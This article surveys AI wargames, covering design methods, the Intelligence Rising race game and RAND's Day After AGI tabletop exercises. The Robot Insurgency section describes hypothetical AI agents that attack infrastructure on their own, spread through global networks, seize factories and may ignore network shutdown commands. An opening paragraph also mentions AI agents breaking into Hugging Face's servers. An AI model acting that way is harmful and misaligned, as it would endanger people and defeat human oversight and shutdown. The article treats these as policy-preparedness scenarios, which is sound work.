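# AI wargames for governments, regulators and militaries

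## What an AI wargame is and how one is designed

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles and then face the consequences, usually against opponents. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and try out plans. Governments, regulators, research institutes and companies now use wargames to prepare for changes that artificial intelligence may bring, and these exercises are usually called "AI wargames".

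An "AI wargame" can be a game about AI or a game run with AI. In a game about AI, people play ministers, generals or chief executives dealing with a crisis that involves an AI system that exists only in the story. In a game run with AI, language models (AI systems that produce text and can follow an instruction to play a role) act as players, write the news that players receive, or serve as umpire, deciding the results of the players' moves. Such a game can be about any subject, such as a border war or a flood. A game can also be both. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), AI systems umpired a game about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face.

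Most wargames run with AI are recent. According to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), earlier attempts at automation largely ignored open-ended games, in which a player may describe any action that would be possible in real life. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the word "wargame" for games with human players and classifies the rest as computer-assisted analysis.

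### Four formats that people confuse

| Format | What participants do | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Choose actions in assigned roles, usually against opponents | Rules, dice or an umpire's judgement, applied to the players' moves |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response to an unfolding scenario | Mostly a script that the organisers wrote beforehand |
| Matrix game | State an action and argue why it would succeed, while others argue against it | An umpire who weighs the arguments, often with the help of dice |
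| Stress test | Calculate or demonstrate whether an institution could withstand a specified shock | A supervisor's threshold, such as the capital a bank must have left |

A wargame differs from a tabletop exercise in how much the players' decisions change what happens next. In a wargame, a bad decision in the morning should still put the player at a disadvantage in the afternoon. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a basic tabletop as one where the scenario stays constant while the group works through a list of problems. A more advanced tabletop adds injects, which are pieces of new information that a facilitator introduces one at a time. The players' decisions may influence what follows, but the organisers have already written most of it. Organisers use the names loosely, and many government "wargames" are tabletop exercises by this test.

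The matrix game is a type of wargame that suits AI policy because it needs no tables of combat results. Chris Engle invented it in 1988. In the rules at Free Engle Matrix Games, players put forward rival arguments about what happens next and each rolls dice for their own. Those who fail the roll drop out, and the last remaining argument comes true. Some professional users have changed the rules to have an umpire judge each argument, and others ask the players to agree on its chance of success.

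### From Prussian map tables to policy

The modern wargame began in Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for a Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, saw it in 1824 and said, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" He recommended it to the whole army. Early players used tables and dice to decide the result of each clash, such as how much damage a cannon did to a line of infantry. This was too slow for real operations, and by the 1870s, as Epstein recounts, many umpires ruled from experience instead. Both methods have been used ever since.

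The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes an early game that affected military planning. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel with 42 ships in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France lost before help could arrive. Britain then reworked its mobilisation plans. The Ministry also credits the game with changing the course of British history. That may overstate its effect, because the Ministry lists the Entente Cordiale with France among the results, and the two countries had signed it in April 1904, before the game.

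Games about politics came later. Germany and Japan used political-military games in their planning in the 1930s, and in the 1960s the research institute RAND used games to think about nuclear war. Cabinet-level exercises on AI have since used RAND's later "Day After" format. Games like these are not played on a map, and they are harder to build. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023), on games about attitudes and behaviour, lists sixteen difficulties, among them many sides instead of two, no clear winner, and actions that take effect in seconds or in years. It offers no definitively proven way to run such a game. Most AI crises would present the same difficulties, including the range of timescales, because software acts in minutes and legislatures need a year.

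### Three purposes that pull the design apart

Francis McHugh, writing for the US Naval War College in 1966, advised designers to choose one main objective for a game, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly distinguishes learning by making decisions from learning by studying the decisions players make. Games meant to provide information are worth dividing further, because looking for unknown problems requires a different game from testing an existing plan.

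When a wargame is meant to teach, the organisers already know the lesson. They can steer players towards it, and an umpire can soften a run of bad luck that would end the class early. If they do the same in a game meant to discover problems, the results will reflect their own expectations. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that nudging results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to chance. A game meant for discovery needs loose rules, players who may do something unexpected, and someone to record everything that happens.

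Testing a plan requires a fixed plan, a strong opponent and, ideally, several runs. The plan's owner must also be willing to see it fail. FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, once commissioned a game about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The players could not agree on a deal and found a better partner elsewhere. The head of the company made them repeat the game several times with different assumptions, and they reached the same result. When he finally asked why nobody had told him the idea was so dumb, an employee replied that it was because the idea was his.

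Most games serve more than one of these purposes to some degree. But an organiser who promises a sponsor all three will find that each design decision favours one of them.

### Building a game, step by step

For example, a government might want to prepare for the discovery that an open-weight AI model helps criminals break into hospital computers. Anyone can download and run the model's files, and the developer cannot recall them.

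A one-day game needs a narrow question. "Who can order hospitals to disconnect, and how quickly?" is about right, while "What would we do about dangerous AI?" is too broad. NATO Allied Command Transformation tells designers to do nothing further until the sponsor has named a problem, and to set no more than three or four objectives. A game with a narrow question will probably miss problems just outside it.

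**The audience.** A health minister can commit the government to a decision but may have only two hours to play, while the minister's officials have two days but lack that authority. Rank also matters because some players refuse to decide anything for fear that colleagues will judge them. One remedy is to run the game with junior staff first, which also serves as a rehearsal.

A scenario's date affects how players behave. If the hospital attack is set next spring, they know the law, the budget and whom to call, but they may defend current policy out of habit. If it is set ten years out, they are freer, but they spend the first hour learning about an invented world and arguing over whether it is plausible. A near date is also risky for AI scenarios because a new model can make them outdated before the game takes place. *Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) describes a way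 to combine near and distant dates. Their 2021 game for the Canadian defence department and Johns Hopkins University opened in 2026 and jumped to 2036 halfway through, so players had to live with the results of their first decisions.

Adding detail also takes time, and designers can easily add too much. Many players will not read a thick briefing, so NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests maps, mock newscasts and short cards instead. Epstein reports that Wallace and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experts about 40 features of crisis exercises. The experts agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing are important, but did not call realism essential. A rough game can also be ready by the time a decision is due. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff called the designer Mark Herman at ten in the morning, and by three he had adapted his commercial board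 game *Gulf Strike* and begun to play.

The hospital game needs roles for the health ministry, the cyber security agency, one or two hospitals, the developer and the criminals. Each extra role brings in an interest that someone would otherwise forget, but leaves everyone less time to act. The harder choice is whether people should play the criminals or a script should set their moves. Live opponents will do things the designer never thought of, while a script keeps the game on its subject. If the opponent is too weak, the sponsor will look good but learn nothing useful.

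Designers decide what players learn in each turn, a round of play in which players receive news, deliberate and decide. For example, a ministry probably shouldn't learn at once that an AI model is behind an attack, since in reality it would first hear that a booking system had failed. At the Royal Navy's wartime tactical unit in Liverpool, players commanding convoy escorts had to view the game through a screen that restricted their view to what a captain would see. Partial information makes decisions more realistic but slower. Players who get too little information become frustrated and start to play against the organisers. A game also needs enough turns for early mistakes to have consequences, but few enough that players have time to think.

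Designers can have players choose moves from a menu or describe their own. With a menu, players decide quickly and the organisers can compare groups, but it excludes unlisted moves, which may be the ones worth finding. Free description allows those moves, but it also leads to long speeches and moves that nobody can compare. Many designers compromise with a turn sheet that limits how many actions a team may take but not what they are.

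**Adjudication.** Someone must now decide whether the order to disconnect works. Under fixed rules, the answer comes from a table and players can see why they lost, but nobody has a reliable table for how hospital managers respond to a ministerial order about AI. Under free adjudication, an expert decides from experience. This is quick and flexible, but the expert's own beliefs can influence the result. The wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin calls the umpire the dominant player because the umpire's rulings determine the game world that everyone else sees.

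Epstein tested how consistently AI umpires rule by having them judge the same 378 player actions twice, with the same dice rolls. On the second run, 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes changed when the umpires could only adjust a figure from the rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 percent when they set the figure themselves. The test did not measure whether the rulings were right, and the results may differ for human umpires. Epstein also takes a method from the designer Tom Mouat for sharing the power to rule. Everyone writes down the odds of success, all reveal them together, and a small group uses the median. Wide disagreement is recorded as a finding.

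Before real players arrive, the team should play the whole game through at least once, and preferably twice.

**Note-taking.** The reasons for players' moves are more important to record than the moves themselves. A note that "the ministry waited until turn three" is of little use without "because nobody knew whether the law covered private hospitals". NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends one or two note-takers for each team, and the UK Ministry of Defence wants the log of lessons open during play because players forget by the end. However, officials who see a stranger writing may speak as if for the record.

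**The debrief and the report.** In the debrief, players and organisers discuss what they learned while it is fresh. Confident people dominate the discussion, as do native speakers in international groups, so a ten-minute written survey before everyone leaves is worthwhile. The after-action report should separate what happened from the organisers' interpretation. A confidential report can name an office that failed to act, but nobody outside the game can learn from it. During the Cold War, governments seldom released the findings from their wargames.

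### Possible, overlooked, but not probable

In the academic year 1902–03, two captains at the naval academy in St Petersburg played a wargame of a war with Japan. They concluded that the best way to beat the Russian squadrons in the Far East was a surprise attack without a declaration of war. Japan began its war with Russia that way at Port Arthur in February 1904. Admiral Rozhestvensky, who had umpired the game, seems to have ignored its report.

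The UK Ministry of Defence, which tells this story, says that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, so it does not treat the story as a successful forecast. Suppose the organisers run the hospital game five times and the ministry in the game never loses control. Even if those runs were fair samples of reality, a disaster with a 45 percent chance of happening would be absent from all five about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05). The runs are not fair samples, because the designer chose the crisis and a few dozen people from similar careers made the decisions. If the umpire gave each attack a 30 percent chance of success and rolled dice, counting successful attacks over a hundred games would only give back roughly the 30 percent that the umpire had guessed.

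Stories like that of Port Arthur also reach handbooks because their predictions came true, and nobody collects the games that foresaw wars which never happened. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that nothing in the war with Japan had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, but he explained that many people had played that war in many different ways. Together they had covered the possibilities, rather than picked the right one in advance.

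However, the UK Ministry of Defence cites work by K. C. Green (2005) in which role play forecast decisions in human conflicts better than a single expert or game theory did. This supports games only narrowly, because guessing what a party to a known dispute will decide is easier than saying how likely the dispute is to arise. A published warning can also lead governments to prevent the outcome it describes. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban give the example of wargames suggesting that an invasion of Taiwan would succeed. If governments responded by strengthening the island's defences and an invasion then failed, the failure would not prove the games wrong.

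A single run of a wargame is enough to reveal a gap in preparations, and the gap is real however likely the scenario is. For example, if the people who would have to disconnect the hospitals are in the room and none of them knows who may give the order, that is a gap whether the attack has a 2 percent chance of happening or a 60 percent chance.

### Games beside written scenarios and expert surveys

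Games compete for money and attention with cheaper ways of thinking about the future of AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares the advantages and limits of nine of these alternatives, from novels to data trends.

Expert surveys collect many views, which cancels out some individual biases, and they can be repeated as the field changes. But they record what experts think and not why, and the experts may all be wrong in the same direction. Avin therefore treats a survey as a snapshot of current belief that predicts the future poorly. Fiction is the most imaginative tool on his list and the least accountable. It has to entertain, which pushes it towards extremes, and it often gives AI a body, although the system that matters may be an algorithm nobody can see.

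Written scenarios by researchers avoid some of this. Researchers can lay out their reasoning step by step, and a hundred thousand people can read a scenario, while a game may reach twenty. The weakness of written scenarios is that one author or a small team decides what everybody does, whereas in a game the person playing the president may refuse to do what the plot requires. Avin values role-play because people with a stake in the outcome explore it together, but he acknowledges that gaps in the group's knowledge can slow or derail the conversation, and that much depends on who is in the room and how well the facilitator runs the game.

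The methods work better together. A survey can suggest a date for the scenario, a written scenario can supply the background, and the game can then show where players depart from it. Avin recommends a similar combination and concluded that realistic role-plays were getting too little attention. That conclusion led directly to his own game, *Intelligence Rising*, which gave him a stake in the method.

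## A board game about the race to build advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams run the governments of the United States and China and large technology companies, all trying to build advanced AI. Its designers have published an outline of the rules and an account of 43 games, so it is possible to compare what happened in play with what the rules encouraged. (A 2026 documentary has the same title, but the British Council (2026) credits its wargame to the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner, not to Avin's team.)

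### From a three-person role play to a game with rules

In July 2017 Avin, who works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and took part in a role play about the future of AI with two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. The role play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game. Avin continued to develop the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

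*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. For the first two years there were hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator decided what happened. The designers asked players to be realistic, but to make about one action in ten something they thought only 10 percent likely in real life. One game, with three people playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a basic income, and 10,000 Chinese settlers about to leave for Mars. Someone had also built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

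Stories like this are fun to play but hard to compare across thirty games, so the designers added a system for research and a fixed cast of eight roles: a president and a defence chief for each country, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. In early play, people given a long list of technologies to research picked at random, took the first one that seemed good enough, or fixed on a distant goal. They also kept funding more advanced AI when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Avin and colleagues attribute the confusion over choices partly to the game itself, though they suspect that real research managers may face something similar.

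### How a turn works

The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the designers simplified it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that most of the evidence comes from. Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. It also has research capacity, which represents researchers, data and computer chips combined.

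Each turn represents two years. Teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions and divides its research capacity between projects without knowing what the others have chosen. A policy action can be anything from a tax to an invasion. Teams may keep their actions or their research secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, using the scores, dice and judgement. Every second turn also includes a US election, which the facilitator settles with a dice roll adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

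Teams do research to move along a technology tree, a chart of which advances they must make before others. It has one lane for language and models of the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, teams can build either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals, or a broad set of specialised AI services. The designers call both "radically transformative", meaning that they expect changes on the scale of farming or the steam engine. Earlier advances create "concerns", such as job losses, which lower a global stability score unless somebody spends an action on them. When a team deploys level-4 AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. A state can also win by building up enough power of one kind, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

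The turn below is an illustration. The numbers are made up and the dice rules are simpler than a facilitator's would be.

| Team | Scores | Policy actions | Research dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Soft 5, hard 7, cyber 4 | Offer visas to AI researchers; propose a safety treaty | 1 on safety |
| Alphabet | Budget 6, cyber 3 | Recruit abroad; lobby against new rules | 4 on a level-3 advance, 2 on safety |
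| Chinese government | Soft 4, hard 5, cyber 6 | Welcome the treaty; hack Alphabet (secret) | 1 on cyber defence |
| Tencent | Budget 5, cyber 3 | Fund scholarships; ask Beijing for chips | 4 on the same level-3 advance |

Suppose a team needs at least one six to make the advance. If Alphabet rolls all six of its dice, its chance of success is 67 percent (1 minus 5/6 to the sixth power). If it sets two dice aside for safety, the chance falls to 52 percent, the same as Tencent's. Alphabet's players can work out this drop before they commit.

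Alphabet rolls a 6, but Tencent does not. The facilitator then resolves China's hack of Alphabet. China rolls a 2 and adds its cyber score of 6, making 8, while Alphabet rolls a 4 and adds 3, making 7, so China gets a copy of Alphabet's work. The facilitator tells only China, so the Americans still think they are ahead when the treaty talks resume. Had the US spent an action lending Alphabet its cyber power, the defence would have totalled 11 and the hack would have failed, but the US had already used both its actions. The visas give Alphabet an extra die next turn. Nobody dealt with the job losses from last turn's products, so global stability drops from 6 to 5.

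### A treaty and a two-minute window

An online game that Gruetzemacher facilitated went wrong in a similar way. The two people playing the US government spent six years of game time on a treaty, which they called the Singapore Agreement after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The four teams agreed to stop most work on more powerful AI and concentrate on safety, but companies that no player controlled continued that work. China's player, who had played before, built up the country's cyber power from the first turn. While hurriedly posting a revised draft of the treaty, that player left out a line committing China not to hack, and the US signed without noticing.

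China's lead in cyber power eventually frightened the Americans, who privately agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty to research cyber weapons. Alphabet's player instead openly pursued human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI. The US had no actions left and about two minutes to object, and the player responsible froze. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the US responded with nuclear weapons. Alphabet then failed its roll for AGI with its one remaining die, and China took over the world.

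The US player who froze later wrote that it was unnerving to have given up on cooperation so easily for a slim chance of winning. The player had never fully decided whether to imitate a real administration or play an altruist in government. The player also wished the game had a victory that all teams could share.

The game is weaker as evidence about treaties than as a memorable experience, because the war started partly from a misunderstanding of the rules. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but did not know how secret actions worked. Gruetzemacher later said that dice should have decided whether the breach stayed secret, but that the move had caught him off guard. A different ruling could have changed the rest of the game, and perhaps its lesson about whether treaties hold.

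### What three facilitators remember of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Avin helped to run 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. Facilitators were meant to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For many of the rest, the study depends on what the facilitators could remember, in some cases after several years.

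Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run the games, organised the collection of these memories. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games, and each then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, what kept happening in the games, and how the facilitator's own views had changed. Finally, the three facilitators sorted their notes into groups together. Starting separately was sensible, although they had already been swapping lessons for years. The results are mostly described as happening "often" or "in quite a few games", with few counts.

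When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games governments joined in by funding companies or buying from them, and in a large minority the two states competed directly. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then put off paying for it until the end. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, adds that no team delayed deploying level-4 AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. But in the Singapore Agreement game, China spent years checking its system before deploying it fully. If that game is among the 43, "no team" is too strong, unless the claim covers only teams with a rival close behind.

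Several teams often reached level 4 in the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to spoil the ending. For example, if two teams each had a 70 percent chance of a safe system, both would succeed only 49 percent of the time. In quite a few games the losing side attacked before the leader could finish, and in a few somebody used nuclear weapons.

Players rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Deals drafted in the last turn did worst. The best endings came after years of building trust, with strict checks on what everyone was doing. Pausing before level 4 also helped, though the paper describes such caution as perhaps less realistic.

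**Theft and chips.** Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. Players who had done well for hours discovered near the end that a rival had stolen everything they had built. The facilitators came to think that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military one, because hacking teams, unlike armies, can grow in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in around a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories mainly to get computing power. Losing the factories slowed AI development without stopping it, and made everybody more suspicious.

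According to the study, unexpected crises can also change a game's direction. Players cause some of these, such as a blockade or a theft on the last turn. The facilitator introduces others, and might announce that an outside start-up has made a breakthrough. The outcome of a crisis the facilitator introduces depends a good deal on how the facilitator thinks the world works.

Running the games also changed the facilitators' views. They now worry more about a war over AI, because a country that is about to lose the race may believe its survival is at stake. They are also more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement protects the independence of Western states, because that outcome would be far better than a catastrophe. They no longer think information and lobbying are enough to change how companies and governments behave, and would rather change the incentives those companies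 and governments face.

These changes of mind are no doubt sincere, but it is hard to say what caused them. The facilitators had watched hundreds of people make choices, and had also spent four years watching the results of their own rules and rulings. During those years, ChatGPT came out and public debate about AI moved in the same direction as their views.

### Rules that build in their own result

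Several of the patterns follow quite closely from how the game works.

| What the facilitators saw | What in the game pushes towards it |
|---|---|
| Companies race ahead and governments react late | The designers deliberately let companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and a government gets only two actions every two years |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the US | Facilitators make the US pass extra checks, which represent Congress or the courts |
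| Teams deceive each other and break agreements | Teams can act in secret, the game is implicitly zero-sum, and the facilitator may invite signatories to cheat |
| AI advances faster than society can adapt | The designers chose a pace faster than their own median estimates |
| Careful players can still lose everything | A dice roll usually decides whether level-4 AI is safe |

A designer can defend each of these choices. US presidents do have to deal with Congress. The designers sped up technology to make players consider that progress might be faster than they expected, and to keep the politics familiar, because players could not convincingly play a president in 2080. They write that, to their chagrin, the exaggerated pace turned out to be more accurate than the one they had believed. But a game cannot provide evidence for something its rules assume, so if companies outpace governments in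 most games, that shows only that the rule works.

A game that starts with a race can still show what people do once one is under way, and some of what players did surprised the people running it. For instance, players of the Chinese government and Tencent tended to sit at one table and plan together, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and never told them to work together. The players' refusal to delay deployment may be another such finding, or they may just have wanted to see how the story ended after four hours of play.

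Changing the rules would help to separate these explanations. Someone could run the game with similar groups at two speeds of progress, or with and without a shared victory, and see which patterns still appear. The designers made one big change in 2023, when they added a tree of government policies alongside the tree of technologies. Comparing the two versions might have shown whether governments still react late when they have better options, but the study excludes games that used the policy tree.

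Another difficulty is who played the game. Players included staff at AI companies, insurers and think tanks, but a large share were students and trainees. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this expertise makes the play more realistic, but it also means that many players had already read the arguments about races and treaties that the game illustrates.

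The players came mostly from Europe and the US, and few had much idea how to play Xi Jinping. They were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and the facilitators doubt that even the confident players were accurate. This matters because one of the study's patterns is that China acts fairly rationally and consistently to reduce the risk of catastrophe. That pattern could reflect how China would behave, but it could equally reflect how Western players who worry about AI safety act when they run a government without elections. The finding that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually ends badly has the same weakness, because even American players struggled to switch from one party's president to the other's.

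Most of these objections appear in the study itself. Its three writers point out that they also designed the game, ran it and supplied the data, and that they are alike in age, gender and academic affiliation. They admit that by focusing on giant companies they missed how much start-ups would matter. They had picked Microsoft mainly for its 2019 investment in OpenAI, and did not foresee how important OpenAI itself would become. They reply that the game is "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes" and that it is still useful for exploring plausible futures because players can try almost anything.

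The game is defensible for teaching, because a race in the rules does no harm as long as players know it is there, and Avin and colleagues say they explain the sped-up timeline in every debrief. It is also fair to use the game to find possibilities, such as a theft in the last turn that undoes a treaty. But the paper also advises governments to consider strict regulation before there is compelling evidence of harm, and to prepare for possible nationalisation of AI companies. There may be good reasons for both, but they would have to come from outside the game. Nationalisation helps in the game partly because facilitators decided what it does.

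### Why the game takes an afternoon

The people with the most say over AI would have to give up half a day to play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the designers had tried hard to make a shorter one, but "it just doesn't work". He did not say why, but it is probably partly because players need a turn or two to learn the rules, and the consequences of theft, broken promises and neglected safety research only appear several turns later.

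Playing online saves travel but seems to reduce the quality of play. People at a table came up with more creative actions, while those at home got distracted by their email. Facilitators also found it harder to follow a game spread over many video calls and private messages.

CSER lists five versions of the game, including a free-form role play for senior decision-makers. In 2022 the team set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to look after the game. The charity has since worked on narrower subjects. SXSW London's festival programme entry *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes a session in which the charity, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented *Science 2030*, a role play about the next five years of AI in science.

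Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring *Intelligence Rising* to officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. Such senior officials seldom have four hours free, and organisers of Cabinet-level exercises have used a two-hour discussion instead.

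## Cabinet-level crisis exercises in the United States and Europe

The two-hour format comes from RAND, which calls the sessions Day After AGI exercises. In each one, 10 to 16 people with no preparation advise an imaginary president on a crisis involving advanced AI. In July 2026 RAND Europe published results from similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

"Cabinet-level" describes the roles in these exercises, and the people playing them may be much more junior. The sessions are tabletop exercises that RAND designed to find out what people ask for when they have to respond to a crisis. They can't show whether a response would have worked, because the second half of the crisis happens regardless of what the players decide in the first.

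### How a Day After exercise works

RAND first used the format for nuclear weapons. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force in which teams had to make policy after somebody used a nuclear weapon against the United States, an ally or a non-aligned country.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the AI version step by step. The players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of departments such as State and the Treasury agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The role play is light. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary, for example, should speak for the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate the real secretary or defend those interests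 to the end.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and they ask questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, which of the options in the briefing might achieve it, and what could follow. The players recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the expert briefs them again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions by what they now know. Some sessions add backcasting, in which players work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

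This leaves little time to talk. If the briefings and the look back take 30 minutes, each of the 13 players has about seven minutes to speak about two national emergencies. That is enough time to say what information is missing, which is most of what RAND wants to know, but not to work out a policy.

The crisis normally happens 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is today. RAND chose a near date because AI is improving quickly. Robot Insurgency used an even nearer date. Its first run was in spring 2025, and the story takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. Smith and colleagues published their report on 22 October 2025, around the time the scenario is set.

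While the players talk, a note-taker records what they ask for and what their discussion implies they would need. Suppose someone asks whether the government can switch off delivery robots, and nobody knows. The note-taker could record an open question (which robots, if any, can be switched off), a missing capability (a way to switch them off) and a missing playbook (who gives the order, and to whom). RAND's analysts later compare the notes from every run and sort them into key issues that the players' decisions depended on, capabilities the government should have, and playbooks it should write.

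The sorting takes judgement, especially when an analyst has to infer a need that no player stated. Smith and colleagues usually report how many runs a point came up in, but seldom how many players made it, so "participants" can mean two people or every player.

### Why RAND starts from the crisis

The format rests on Smith and colleagues' claim that the US government probably won't deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be so large and are so hard to foresee. They expect that policy will more likely develop through particular incidents that demand a response. A government can still prepare for such incidents, even if it can't predict which ones will happen.

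Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on international rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. Both arguments are predictions about politics, and there are counterexamples, such as the European Union's AI Act, which passed in 2024 without a disaster to prompt it. The exercises are useful even if the claim is only partly true, because officials in a country with a thorough AI law still need to know whom to call during an attack.

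In the RAND testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) argues that the government should plan in advance for contingencies such as losing control of an AI system or a technological surprise that puts China ahead. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, likewise says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

One risk of this approach is that officials spend their two hours on the day after a disaster rather than the year before it, when prevention might be cheaper. Backcasting partly makes up for this, but only some sessions include it.

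### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months. It opens after a large cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack targets software-controlled machines: driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

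All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because what they wanted to do about China depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, the players needed China's cooperation quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread.

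A government can hardly ask China for help with network security while mobilising against it. Suppose the committee puts the chance that China was responsible at 50 percent, a rogue AI agent at 40 percent and terrorists at 10 percent. If it acts on the most likely explanation, there is still a 50 percent chance that it is threatening a country whose help it needs. More evidence might change those numbers, but the players also feared further attacks, and said that this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive measures. Waiting for evidence would therefore have become harder over time.

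Players looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Some of these steps could still do harm, since isolating a data centre also cuts off everyone who depends on it. Players admitted that they couldn't estimate the wider social and economic effects of their emergency measures.

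In every run, players also doubted that the government could shut down the machines on a large scale, and they asked for a way to turn off only the riskiest systems. That would require a record of which systems are in use and cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted a physical switch inside each machine, since a compromised robot might ignore an instruction sent over the network. In the two runs where players discussed how to introduce such switches, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. Attackers would have reason to seek control of a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city.

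The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate and have no known motives.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to understand what goals such an AI might have, so that somebody could try to talk to it. All four said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that a private channel to Beijing on this danger should exist before the crisis.

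Players in one group noticed that agents on this scale would probably have got into the telephone and data networks too. The rest of the response depended on calling companies, allies and the public, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. Only one group in four raised this, which is a good reason to run the same scenario more than once.

In two groups, some players wanted a kind of civil defence in which members of the public might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. The players agreed only that the government needed a message for the public.

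RAND had already put some of these conclusions into the scenario. In its outline of the first turn, the government is struggling to attribute the attack, considering military options against other states, and thinking about shutting down digital systems. The first decision listed for players is how to respond when they don't know whom to blame, so it isn't surprising that attribution, deterrence and shutdowns came up. As with *Intelligence Rising*, the more informative results are those that weren't scripted, such as the compromised telephones, the argument over civilians, and how much players differed in what they wanted from China.

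Smith and colleagues also chose the threat. They say they "chose to lean into" loss of control because the danger could be very large, although it is unclear how it would come about. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, and its named donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, two prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over findings. The four groups discussed a rogue AI agent because RAND gave them one, so their discussions are not evidence that officials rank that danger highly.

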